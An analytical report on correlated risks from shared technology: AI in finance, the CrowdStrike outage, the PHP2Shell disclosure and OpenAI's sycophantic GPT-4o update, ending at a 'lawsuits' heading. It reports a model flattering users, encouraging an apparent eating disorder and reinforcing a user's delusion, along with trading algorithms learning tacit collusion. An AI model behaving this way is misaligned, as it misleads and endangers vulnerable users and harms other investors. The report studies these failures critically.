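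Pre-trade limits of the kind Knight lacked block orders that exceed them before they reach the market, and stop controls (often called kill switches) disconnect a faulty system. Both would have greatly reduced Knight's loss, but they might not have stopped the flash crash, because the mutual fund company meant to sell those contracts and the other firms were trading within their own limits.

Pre-trade limits apply to each firm separately, so they will let through trades by 50 firms that are each safe alone but risky together. A circuit breaker reacts to the combined effect only after it causes a sudden price move on an exchange. It can't detect a risky position that many firms build up slowly, a loan model that underestimates defaults, or a supplier outage. Adrian (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, a speech to central bankers, warned that AI could bring fast automated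 trading to private and less centralised markets, where such tools may work less well.

The record since 2010 is fairly reassuring about the risks of speed alone. Cecchetti and colleagues note that flash crashes have so far affected few institutions and that prices have recovered quickly. The concern is that AI could lead many more firms to react quickly and in the same way.

### When similar models take similar positions

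*Good AI, bad for banks?* (Kerbl, 2025) compares how five institutions, including the International Monetary Fund and the Bank of England, assess AI's risks to financial stability. The risks they name most often are opaque models, herding, cyberattacks and dependence on a few suppliers.

Similar models can make a market fragile even when each one behaves reasonably. In a simple example, 50 funds own the same bond. Each fund uses a model that sells part of its holding once the price has fallen by a certain amount, and each sale lowers the price by another 0.1% of the starting price. In one version of this market, every model sells after a fall of 3%. In the other, one fund sells at 0.5%, the next at 1%, and so on up to 25%.

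| Initial fall | Total fall if all triggers are the same | Total fall if triggers vary |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | 2.9% | 3.6% |
| 3.0% | 8.0% | 3.7% |

After a 2.9% shock, no funds sell in the market with identical models, so it looks safer. A slightly larger shock makes all 50 funds sell and brings the total fall to 8%. With varied triggers, only seven funds sell in either case. A supervisor who had seen only small shocks would reasonably, but wrongly, prefer the identical models.

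Reliance on the same models is the financial version of the algorithmic monoculture that critics of hiring software worry about, and it predates AI. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that risk managers learn the same theory from the same textbooks, and that four companies have more than half the market for financial risk management software. They think AI may increase this reliance, and that ordinary stress tests would not capture it well because they track what banks owe one another rather than which models they share.

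Lending carries a similar risk, though it would develop more slowly. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in its April report on AI, *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), that a weakness in a widely used model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk and so lend too cheaply. Adrian worries that models that do well in normal times may behave differently in a credit downturn. Nobody can fully test this in advance, because models learn from past data and severe downturns are rare.

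### Do language models herd?

Some evidence suggests that language models follow the crowd less than people do. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee gave language models a trading game that other researchers had earlier run with finance professionals.

In a simplified version of the game, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each trader gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time, sees what earlier traders did, and then buys, sells or does nothing. After each trade the price moves to the asset's expected value.

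Suppose the first three traders all had good hints and bought. The odds that the asset is worth 100 are then (0.7/0.3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which gives a price of 93. The fourth trader gets a bad hint, which reduces the odds to about 5.4 to 1. She now values the asset at only 84, so she should sell. If she buys because everyone else did, she is herding. The price already reflects everything the earlier trades revealed, so in this version no trader can expect to gain by ignoring her own hint.

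The language models made the rational choice between 61% and 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. The models relied mostly on their own information, which suggests that AI advice could produce fewer bubbles in which people buy only because others are buying. Hansen and Lee also tested a version in which following the crowd can be rational, because traders may know something the price does not yet reflect. In that version, the models could be led to herd when explicitly told to maximise profit.

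The result is encouraging about imitation, but it doesn't show that markets full of language models would be more diverse. In the game, every trader gets a separate hint. If 50 traders each follow their own, and the asset is worth 100, about 35 will buy and 15 will sell. But if all 50 ask the same model to interpret the same news report, they may all buy, even though none of them has copied anybody. This is more likely because different companies' language models tend to make the same mistakes, as researchers found when they studied hiring.

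An experiment to address this would have to give the agents the same news and vary how many of them used the same model. The Bank of England is working on something similar with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor at the Bank of England, says in *Agents of change* that the aim is to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Breeden also says that trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though this could change quickly.

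### Speed, opacity and collusion

Faster reactions leave less time for anyone to intervene. Knight's staff had 45 minutes to intervene and made things worse. Breeden thinks a person cannot realistically approve everything an AI agent does, which weakens human oversight as a safeguard here. She suggested that markets might need the equivalent of a kill switch to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty models caused a collapse. Somebody would have to decide when to use it, probably within minutes, and stopping trading by mistake would leave blameless investors unable to sell.

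Opacity makes it harder for supervisors to find shared exposures before a crisis. Cecchetti and colleagues compare the problem to the case of the insurer AIG, which by 2008 was connected to much of the financial system, although its trading partners could not see how exposed it was. When AIG got into difficulty, its trading partners rushed to close their positions. The discovery of a flaw in a popular model could cause a similar rush if firms suddenly doubted every position based on it.

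Trading algorithms may also learn to collude. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated a market in which several algorithms learned by trial and error how aggressively to trade on private information. The algorithms could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. They still earned more than competition would have allowed, in two ways:

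- In calm markets, they learned to trade cautiously and to punish aggressive trading, which they inferred from price movements, by trading aggressively themselves.
- In noisier markets, an algorithm that had lost money on an aggressive trade through bad luck tended to give up on aggressive trading for good. When all of them learned this same mistaken lesson, they competed less.

In the second case, the profits come from a shared error in learning, without any agreement. Laws against collusion generally require one, so they are hard to apply here. The simulated market was small and simple, and its algorithms were not language models, so the study shows only that such collusion is possible. The direct harm would be mainly worse prices for other investors, rather than a crash. But the Bank of England's committee raised the more alarming possibility that a model might learn that it profits from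 market stress and start acting to cause it.

### How much finance relies on the same suppliers

It is easier to measure how many financial firms use AI than how much they depend on the same models and suppliers. Canadian regulators reported that the share of financial institutions using AI rose from about 30% in 2019 to 50% in 2023, and projected 70% for 2026 (Randall, 2026, *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*). In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of firms already used AI.

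In the British survey, a third of all AI uses came from outside companies. The three most commonly named providers accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers. These are shares of mentions, not of spending or critical services, so they show concentration but not how much damage a failure would do. Only 2% of uses involved fully autonomous decisions, and nearly half of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used. The survey predates most of today's agents, so the 2% figure is probably out of date.

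In November 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB) published Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026), which focuses on banks and asset managers. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports its main conclusion, that firms can share a risk even when they use AI for different tasks. One bank might use AI to detect fraud and another bank might use it to score borrowers, but both can lose the service on the same day if they rely on the same provider.

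The study also cites Eurostat's finding that about 20% of EU enterprises used AI in 2025, 6.5 percentage points more than in 2024. That figure covers all industries, so it is a poor guide to AI use at banks, but it matters because banks lend to these companies and suffer if AI disrupts them.

How banks use AI affects how serious an outage would be. Customer support, fraud detection and checks for money laundering are among the most common uses, according to a shorter note by Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues. A bank could probably manage without a chatbot for a day, but if it lost its fraud detection, it would have to choose between blocking payments and letting them through unchecked. Other customers of the same supplier would face the same choice at the same time.

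A fall in the value of AI companies is a separate risk that would exist even if no bank used their products. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that current prices depend on very ambitious earnings forecasts, that AI companies are taking on more debt, and that they finance one another's purchases, which makes real demand hard to judge. Adrian adds that some companies are borrowing for long periods to buy chips that may soon be obsolete. In June, he didn't think the boom looked like a classic bubble, partly because profits had kept beating expectations and investors still distinguished between strong and weak companies. The two risks would combine if a financial collapse forced a major AI provider to cut off its customers.

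### What macroprudential supervision covers

To limit shared risks, supervisors of the whole financial system can make banks build up extra capital in good times, require more capital from banks whose failure would hurt many others, limit how much a bank lends to one borrower, and restrict risky mortgages. In a crisis, central banks can lend to banks that are solvent but short of cash.

Cecchetti and colleagues conclude that these tools are likely sufficient for a financial system full of AI, provided that authorities adjust them. Banks may need more cash on hand, for example, if depositors' AI tools can move money faster. But they also acknowledge that provider concentration and model uniformity may require "fundamental changes beyond the current prudential framework". This caveat seems more important than the general conclusion, because those are the two features of AI most closely tied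 to correlated failure.

Bank capital can absorb the loss when similar models misprice similar loans, whatever caused the mistake, but it can't restore a service that has stopped working. Most macroprudential tools also don't apply to AI companies, which are not financial institutions and are mostly based outside the EU. European macroprudential authorities can therefore act on a bank that uses a model, but not on the company that makes it.

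Cecchetti and colleagues propose that AI providers should have a financial stake in the results, that firms should have to show they understand the AI they use, and that financial products should be labelled to show how they use AI. A stake would give providers a reason to care about rare failures, but it requires clear liability rules, which don't yet exist. Labels would help customers but would reveal little about systemic risk unless they also included the model's name.

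### The EU's power over technology suppliers

The EU has gone around part of this problem with the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. The UK has a comparable regime for critical suppliers, as Raconteur's *Banking on AI resilience* notes. The European system works like this:

1. Every bank, insurer and other financial firm covered by the act keeps a register of its contracts with technology suppliers and gives it to the authorities.
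2. The EU's three supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and markets, combine the registers. They look at how many firms depend on each supplier, how important those firms are, and how easily they could switch.
3. They designate the most important suppliers as critical, and one of the three authorities takes charge of overseeing each.
4. That authority can demand documents, inspect premises and make recommendations. A supplier that doesn't cooperate risks a daily fine of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months.
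5. The supplier has 60 days to say whether it will follow the recommendations or to explain why not. If it refuses, national supervisors can, as a last resort, order financial firms to stop using the service.

The registers let the authorities count how many banks would be affected if a particular supplier failed. This is rare, because deployers are usually examined one at a time.

The first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. None of them mainly develops AI models. The list still covers some of the banks' dependence on such models, because many banks use them through one of these cloud companies, and Google develops its own. But a bank may buy fraud software from a small vendor that relies on a large model. The registers only have to list important subcontractors when a service supports a critical 

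function, so a supervisor could miss the bank's dependence on the model if the bank classifies the function as less important.

More fundamentally, the act covers only whether technology keeps working and stays secure. A reliable and secure model would meet that standard even if it advised every bank to sell the same bonds on the same afternoon. The last resort, ordering banks to leave a supplier, is also hardest to use where it matters most, because ordering hundreds of banks to leave the same supplier could cause the disruption that the authorities want to prevent.

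The ECB study recommends that authorities learn more about how firms use AI, supervise the most important suppliers more closely and adapt market safeguards. Stress tests could provide some of the missing information. In the kind Breeden describes, firms say how they would respond to a shock, learn what the others would do, and respond again over several rounds. This can reveal that they all plan to sell to the same buyers. If the firms use AI agents, supervisors could in principle run the agents through the test instead of asking managers to predict their behaviour, provided that firms or suppliers gave supervisors access.

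Breeden also asked whether, in case a shared system fails anyway, important firms should keep completely separate backup systems or be able to rebuild their core systems quickly from nothing. One bank could also take over another's basic services for a while, as Ukrainian banks have prepared to do since 2022. These measures would help whether the cause was an AI model, a cyberattack or a faulty update. But they are expensive, and a backup that runs on the same supplier's software would fail along with the original.

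## Shared software: the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 and the PHP flaws of 2026

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. AI played no part in it. In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Researchers had used AI in the audits that showed how dangerous the flaws were.

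In both cases a huge number of organisations ran the same code, so one mistake exposed all of them. CrowdStrike could update its customers' computers within minutes, which is how the fault reached so many. Nobody can do that for PHP, so the fixes had to pass through many distributors and hosting companies while attackers tried to exploit the flaws first.

### How one update crashed 8.5 million computers

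CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches computers for signs of an attack. Its sensor runs in the innermost part of Windows, where malicious software can't easily switch it off but where a serious error stops the whole machine. The company regularly sends the sensors small files that describe what to look for. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage to a mistake made months earlier:

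1. In February 2024 CrowdStrike gave the sensor a new type of detection rule. The specification listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.
2. In March the company tested the new type successfully. The test rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never had to look at it.
3. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July CrowdStrike sent out the first rule that did need the 21st input. The program that checks such files before release approved it, because it also assumed there were 21.
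4. Sensors looked for the missing input, read memory they should not have read, and crashed Windows.
5. At 05:27 CrowdStrike withdrew the file. Many computers that had already crashed could not restart normally, and staff had to delete the file from them by hand.

CrowdStrike relied on its March tests for the July release, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Several later updates had caused no trouble, but neither they nor the tests showed whether a rule that used the 21st input would work. Knight Capital had made a similar mistake when it changed its trading software without retesting an old function.

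CrowdStrike also sent the file to everyone at once. If it had started with 1% of the affected computers and waited two hours, it would probably have crashed about 85,000 of them instead of 8.5 million. Some customers ran an older version of the sensor as a precaution, but this didn't protect them because the detection files went to all supported versions. The company now releases these files in stages and lets customers decide when to receive them.

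Computers running Linux or macOS did not use the faulty file and kept working, as CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* confirms. An organisation with mixed systems could therefore continue some of its work. Many customers were operating again within hours, and about 99% of Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024).

### Who paid for the outage

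Microsoft estimated that the outage hit fewer than 1% of all Windows computers. The losses were large because many of those computers belonged to organisations that other people depend on. The insurance company Parametrix put the direct cost to the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion, and expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of it.

CrowdStrike's standard contract limited its liability to roughly the fees a customer had paid. The company apologised and offered customers extra services and longer subscriptions, which cost it far less than customers had lost. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at $500 million. It sued in Georgia, alleging that CrowdStrike would have found the error by testing the update on a single computer. In May 2025 a judge allowed most of the case to continue, including a claim of gross negligence. A contractual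 limit on liability may not protect a company that was grossly negligent.

CrowdStrike's lawyer expected Delta to lose its case or win only "single-digit millions", at most 2% of the losses Delta claims. CrowdStrike also blames Delta for recovering much more slowly than other airlines. That argument is reasonable for the later days of the disruption, but not for the first crash.

People without a contract with CrowdStrike have done worse in court. A federal judge in Texas dismissed a suit by airline passengers in 2025 and one by CrowdStrike's shareholders in January 2026. None of these three rulings made the company pay anything. CrowdStrike's customers and their insurers bore most of the cost of the outage, whereas Knight Capital bore most of the cost of its own mistake.

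### What coordinated disclosure is for

Under coordinated disclosure, researchers who find a software flaw report it privately to the developers, so that attackers don't learn of it before anyone can fix it. The developers prepare a fix and share it under embargo with the companies that distribute the software, and then everyone publishes at the same time. Researchers usually set a deadline so that developers can't put off a fix indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days.

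The practice assumes that nobody else will find the flaw during that time, and that users can install the fix before attackers learn from it how to exploit the flaw. The PHP case cast doubt on both assumptions.

The flaws, which researchers named PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on someone else's server. The PHP Foundation, the non-profit that funds much of PHP's development, gives the main account of their history in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) adds Chainguard's version of the last few days of that history. Chainguard is a company that distributes secured copies of open-source software. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) covers the first attacks.

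| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer notices signs of one of the flaws after an outside audit. The security team can't agree on a fix. |
| 11 August 2026 | The security firm Calif reports a working attack. OpenAI independently reports the same underlying problem on the same day. |
| 24 August | The security company Wiz reports further ways to attack it. |
| 16 October | One of the researchers tells Chainguard that something is coming in PHP. Chainguard finds the problem itself that night, using an AI model and a basic prompt. |
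| 17 October | The first attempted attacks take place. |
| 20 October | Identifying numbers for the flaws spread online. PHP's developers bring the release forward from 22 to 21 October. |
| 21 October, 07:41 UTC | Chainguard publishes fixed versions, breaking the embargo. |
| 21 October, about 14:00 UTC | PHP releases the fixes to everyone. Attempted attacks multiply soon afterwards. |

### Why the fix took two years and the secret lasted ten weeks

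In 2024 PHP's developers thought an attack might be possible but knew of no way to carry one out. Each possible fix had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's software, and the security team made decisions by consensus. Work on a fix stopped and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation calls this "a structural failure" and says the team can now decide by majority.

Giving theoretical flaws low priority made sense when few people had the skill to turn them into working attacks, but it makes less sense now. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) describes a new group of researchers using AI to turn bugs that others had set aside into working attacks. Other projects presumably have similar backlogs, so old decisions to ignore a bug may no longer be safe.

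Once the developers took the flaw seriously, they needed 71 days to fix it. That is within the usual 90, but it may still be too long if AI makes flaws easier to find. Suppose that 50 other groups are looking for flaws in PHP, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding this one on any given day. The chance that none of them finds it in 71 days is about 97%. If AI raises the daily chance to 1 in 1,000, that falls to about 3%. With a one-week embargo, the chance that none of them finds it before the embargo ends would still be about 70%.

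The calculation assumes that the groups search independently. Groups that use the same model may all find the same flaw in the same week, or all miss it. Chainguard's discovery is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a researcher had told the company where to look. OpenAI and Calif had no such hint and still reported the same problem on the same day, though both worked on PHP in the same OpenAI programme.

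Ordinary human mistakes caused the leak. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working. Calif deleted the video, but copies spread and helped others try to reproduce the attack. A forum user who didn't know about the restrictions also gave away the news, as described in the Tom's Hardware headline *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. Close to 100 vendors knew about the flaws by then, so a leak was likely.

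Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, defends publishing early. He says the flaw was easy to find, much about the fixes was already public, and other security companies had confirmed attacks. He thinks the rules of coordinated disclosure allow early release in that situation, and Chainguard made its fixed versions available to everybody. Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member, replies that companies had seen only probes and attempted attacks, and that nobody had confirmed one that worked.

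Adermann has the stronger case on the facts, since the early reports describe only attempts. PHP's developers had reserved the right to release early if they saw "evidence of active exploitation", as Redmond (2026) reported in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*. The two sides mostly agreed on the rule but disagreed about what counted as evidence or who should decide. Chainguard's customers gained about six hours, during which attackers could study the fix while other distributors were still packaging it, although no known break-in resulted.

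### What happened after the patch

Greig reported that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, according to *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026). Each decision was sensible for the organisation that made it, but together they caused a correlated outage without a successful attack, much as trading firms' separate safety controls removed buyers from the market in 2010.

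By late October there had been no mass exploitation, and attackers had succeeded only against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable. The security analyst Sanabria knew of no real breaches and found that none of the publicly available attack programs worked. He wrote that "we lucked out" because the flaws are hard to exploit, but added that this was true only for now.

Later accounts mostly agree. The main exception is the headline of Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, which describes the attack as "ravaging" servers on 4 November. This is hard to reconcile with the other reports. On 3 December, Irei was still asking whether the affair had been a real emergency or mass hysteria, which would be an unlikely question after a wave of known break-ins. However, some break-ins could still be undiscovered.

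Quick patching probably helped, but it can't fully explain the absence of mass break-ins. PHP's developers no longer fix versions older than 8.2, and Greig cites an estimate by the security group Cisco Talos that about half of vulnerable systems may never receive a patch. Another analysis found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that no longer get updates. Attackers still had plenty of targets, so the difficulty of the attack seems to have mattered more than the speed of the response, but the next flaw may be easier to exploit.

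Servers patched in October needed another update in November. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws on 19 November, including one that an October fix had not fully closed.

### Who maintains software that nobody buys

PHP is free and licensed without a warranty, so a business that suffers a break-in has no supplier to sue. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes the team as a small group of volunteers and contractors. AI has added to their work. Between July and mid-October 2026, they disclosed 15 flaws and dealt with more than 100 reports that were wrong, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. They use AI to sort reports, but a person makes every decision.

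The PHP Foundation wants the companies that rely on PHP to pay for its security, as Constantin (2026) reported in *A structural failure*. The Foundation's problem is a tragedy of the commons, because each company can leave the cost to the others. Supervising suppliers is unlikely to solve this. The registers that European banks keep of their technology contracts would list CrowdStrike but generally not PHP, because there is no contract for it.

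### When no developer can issue a fix

Coordinated disclosure is harder when the flaw is in mathematics that many products share. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced, in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and say the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers are unaffected. In July, by contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gave full details of an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that nobody had yet deployed. A weakness in an algorithm already in use can't be patched in one place, because everyone who uses it has to move to another.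 Telling a government first gives it time to protect its own networks and organise the move, but also a chance to exploit the weakness against others, which outsiders can't easily rule out. Fortunately, the move to new standards has already begun, as the cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out in July (quoted in Willison, 2026).

### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

In August 2026, a month after AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in a letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that they fear AI will make advanced hacking cheap enough to threaten hospitals and water treatment plants. The letter also says AI is already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses, according to The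 Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Some of the signatories sell AI or security products, so they gain from both messages. But intelligence agencies, which have less commercial interest, had given a similar timetable in June.

Defenders have several advantages. They can search for flaws first, because AI companies restrict access to their strongest cybersecurity models. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) explains that OpenAI's programme gave PHP's developers such access. One fix can also protect everyone who installs it, and old code contains a limited number of serious flaws. The PHP flaws had been in the code for more than a decade, and AI helped researchers demonstrate the danger before any criminal is known to have done so. If developers remove old flaws faster than they add new ones, defence should get easier.

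Attackers, however, need only one flaw and one unpatched server. AI speeds up finding flaws much more than it speeds up installing fixes, which still depends on thousands of separate organisations. Lorenc says Chainguard has been handling hundreds of disclosures a day for three months. Each published fix also shows attackers where to look on machines that don't have it yet.

In its November 2026 review, which includes a special feature on AI and cyber risk, the ECB warns that rising cyber threats and heavy reliance on a few outside providers both add to operational risk. Break-ins become more likely as attacks get easier to carry out, and they can happen at many organisations at once when those organisations use the same software.

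Judging by the evidence from PHP, AI probably helps defenders more than attackers when software has active developers and its users update quickly, but helps attackers more when either is missing. Sanabria's list of products that contain PHP includes a twelve-year-old home router, which few owners will ever update.

Automatic updates would help the slowest users most, but an automatic update also crashed 8.5 million computers. Releasing updates in stages limits that danger, but it lets attackers study the fix while some users are still waiting for it, which was the complaint against Chainguard. A delay of a few hours is clearly worth it for a routine file like CrowdStrike's. When attackers are already exploiting a flaw, though, the supplier may have to test the fix on its own machines for as long as it can risk waiting, then send it to everyone at once.

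## Consumer chatbots: one model update that reached hundreds of millions of people

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users talked to. The new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, and OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two accounts of the mistake.

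OpenAI can change ChatGPT for everyone within about a day, whereas no single organisation could fix PHP on every server. GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default model by October 2025, but the case is still useful because OpenAI described in unusual detail which checks it ran and why they failed.

### How training for approval produced flattery

Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. Some replies were embarrassing, but others were dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT wrote slogans in praise of hunger when a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for encouragement.

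The second and longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company trains an update:

1. Engineers take a base model and train it on examples of ideal responses, written by people or by other models.
2. They give the model prompts and have it write its own responses.
3. They score each response with several reward signals, which cover such things as whether it is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.
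4. They adjust the model so that high-scoring kinds of response become more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely.

The signals chosen and their weights shape how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also gave the model newer data and changed how it used its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

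A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a user asks about a bad business plan. An honest reply scores 8 out of 10 for quality and 5 for user approval, and a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. The total depends on how much weight approval gets:

| Weight on user approval | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 30% | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

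If two changes each add ten percentage points to the weight on approval, the honest reply still scores higher with either change alone. With both, the flattering reply scores higher, so training makes the model more flattering. Engineers who tested the changes separately would not have found the problem.

### Why the update passed its tests

OpenAI checked its updates in four main ways before release:

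| Check | What it covered | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Did not block the release |
| Expert testers | How the model came across in conversation | Some thought it felt "slightly off" |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

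None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but it had not made this work part of the release process. It also had not explicitly told the expert testers to look for sycophancy, and some of them were more concerned about the model's tone and style.

The user trial had a more basic flaw, because it relied partly on the same ratings that had helped to train the model. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, training on their ratings produces a flattering model, and testing with their ratings makes that model look like an improvement. CrowdStrike's release check was similarly flawed because it contained the same mistake it was meant to catch.

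The trial was also a kind of staged release, the remedy CrowdStrike adopted after its outage. Staged release works well when the first users affected by a fault can notice it. Users can easily tell when a computer has crashed, but someone who enjoys being told that a bad idea is brilliant may not complain.

A few experts felt uneasy about the update despite its good results. OpenAI released it because the users in the trial had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". The decision is understandable, since a company that stopped for every vague doubt would release very little. But a delay would have done little harm, because the existing version of GPT-4o worked and nobody urgently needed a new personality. OpenAI also had a complete view of the system and could have stopped the release, so one more test, or giving more weight to its own testers' concerns, could have protected every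 user at once.

### The withdrawal and the rules since

By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives in every conversation, which considerably reduced the problem. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users did not have to do anything, unlike CrowdStrike's customers, who had to repair many computers by hand. But OpenAI could not take back advice that people had already received.

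OpenAI promised to block a release over issues such as deception, hallucination and personality, even when its metrics look good. It said it would test for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and publish the known limitations of even small updates. In October 2025, it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models (*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). It did not say what result would block a release.

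In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. Two months later the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of these protections did not work as intended, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). OpenAI's release practice is therefore stricter than in April 2025, at least on paper, but the company still writes most of the rules and decides whether it has met them.

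### How rare failures add up

Even a well-designed trial can miss a rare failure. Suppose an update does serious harm to one user in 100,000. A trial with 10,000 users has about a 90% chance of including nobody who would be harmed. At the same rate, the update would harm 5,000 of 500 million users. A company would need about 300,000 people in its trial for a 95% chance of including at least one such person, and somebody would still have to notice that person's conversation among the others.

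OpenAI's October 2025 estimates indicate how many people are vulnerable when they use ChatGPT. It estimated that in a given week, 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% seemed unusually attached to the chatbot. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts the first two groups at 1.2 million and 560,000 people, based on ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users. The groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added to get a total.

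These figures count people in distress, not people whom ChatGPT harmed. Any population of 800 million includes many people with suicidal thoughts, and a good reply might help some of them. The figures show how many people a change in the model could affect, for better or worse.

These estimates are also uncertain, because signs of distress are rare and any way of detecting them will raise false alarms. Suppose the true share of users with suicidal plans is 0.10%, or 800,000 people, and a detector finds 80% of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else, it will flag 640,000 people correctly and about 560,000 by mistake. The total is again 1.2 million, but nearly half are false alarms, and the detector has missed 160,000 people at risk. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms and that its estimates may change materially.

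It is harder to say how many of these people get a bad reply. OpenAI tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. By its automated grading, an updated GPT-5 responded as intended in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the previous version. The company had picked conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be much lower. If it were 1%, 12,000 of the 1.2 million people would get a bad reply every week. OpenAI estimated that its changes had cut such replies by 65%, which would reduce the number to 4,200. The clinicians who graded responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so what counts as a bad reply is partly a matter of opinion.

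### Does the chatbot cause the harm?

Evidence that ChatGPT causes or worsens distress is much weaker than evidence that distressed people use it. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) in its lawsuit against OpenAI collects much of the research that critics rely on, including a study of people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who spent more time with it each day were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. The study was a randomised trial, but participants chose how much time to spend, so loneliness may have led to heavy use.

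Florida also cites a study in which people who used AI to diagnose themselves were wrong as often as people who did so without help. This suggests that the AI didn't help, but not that it made anyone worse off. In other research, investigators posed as troubled teenagers and got alarming answers. In 90% of cases in one experiment, chatbots supported a fictional depressed teenager's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month. This is good evidence of what chatbots write, but not of how real teenagers respond.

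In one case, ChatGPT appears to have reinforced a user's delusion rather than merely failing to detect it. Allan Brooks, who had not finished high school, spent weeks discussing mathematics with ChatGPT. It convinced him that he had broken modern cryptography and urged him to warn government agencies. When he asked whether it was only playing a role, it said the discovery was real. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

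The April update could have provided better evidence than any of these studies, because it changed the model for everyone at nearly the same time and OpenAI reversed it within days. If signs of delusion or crisis rose during those days and fell afterwards, the update would be a likely cause. Only OpenAI has the data to check this, and it did not report doing so in either of its accounts of the update.

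### What the lawsuits claim

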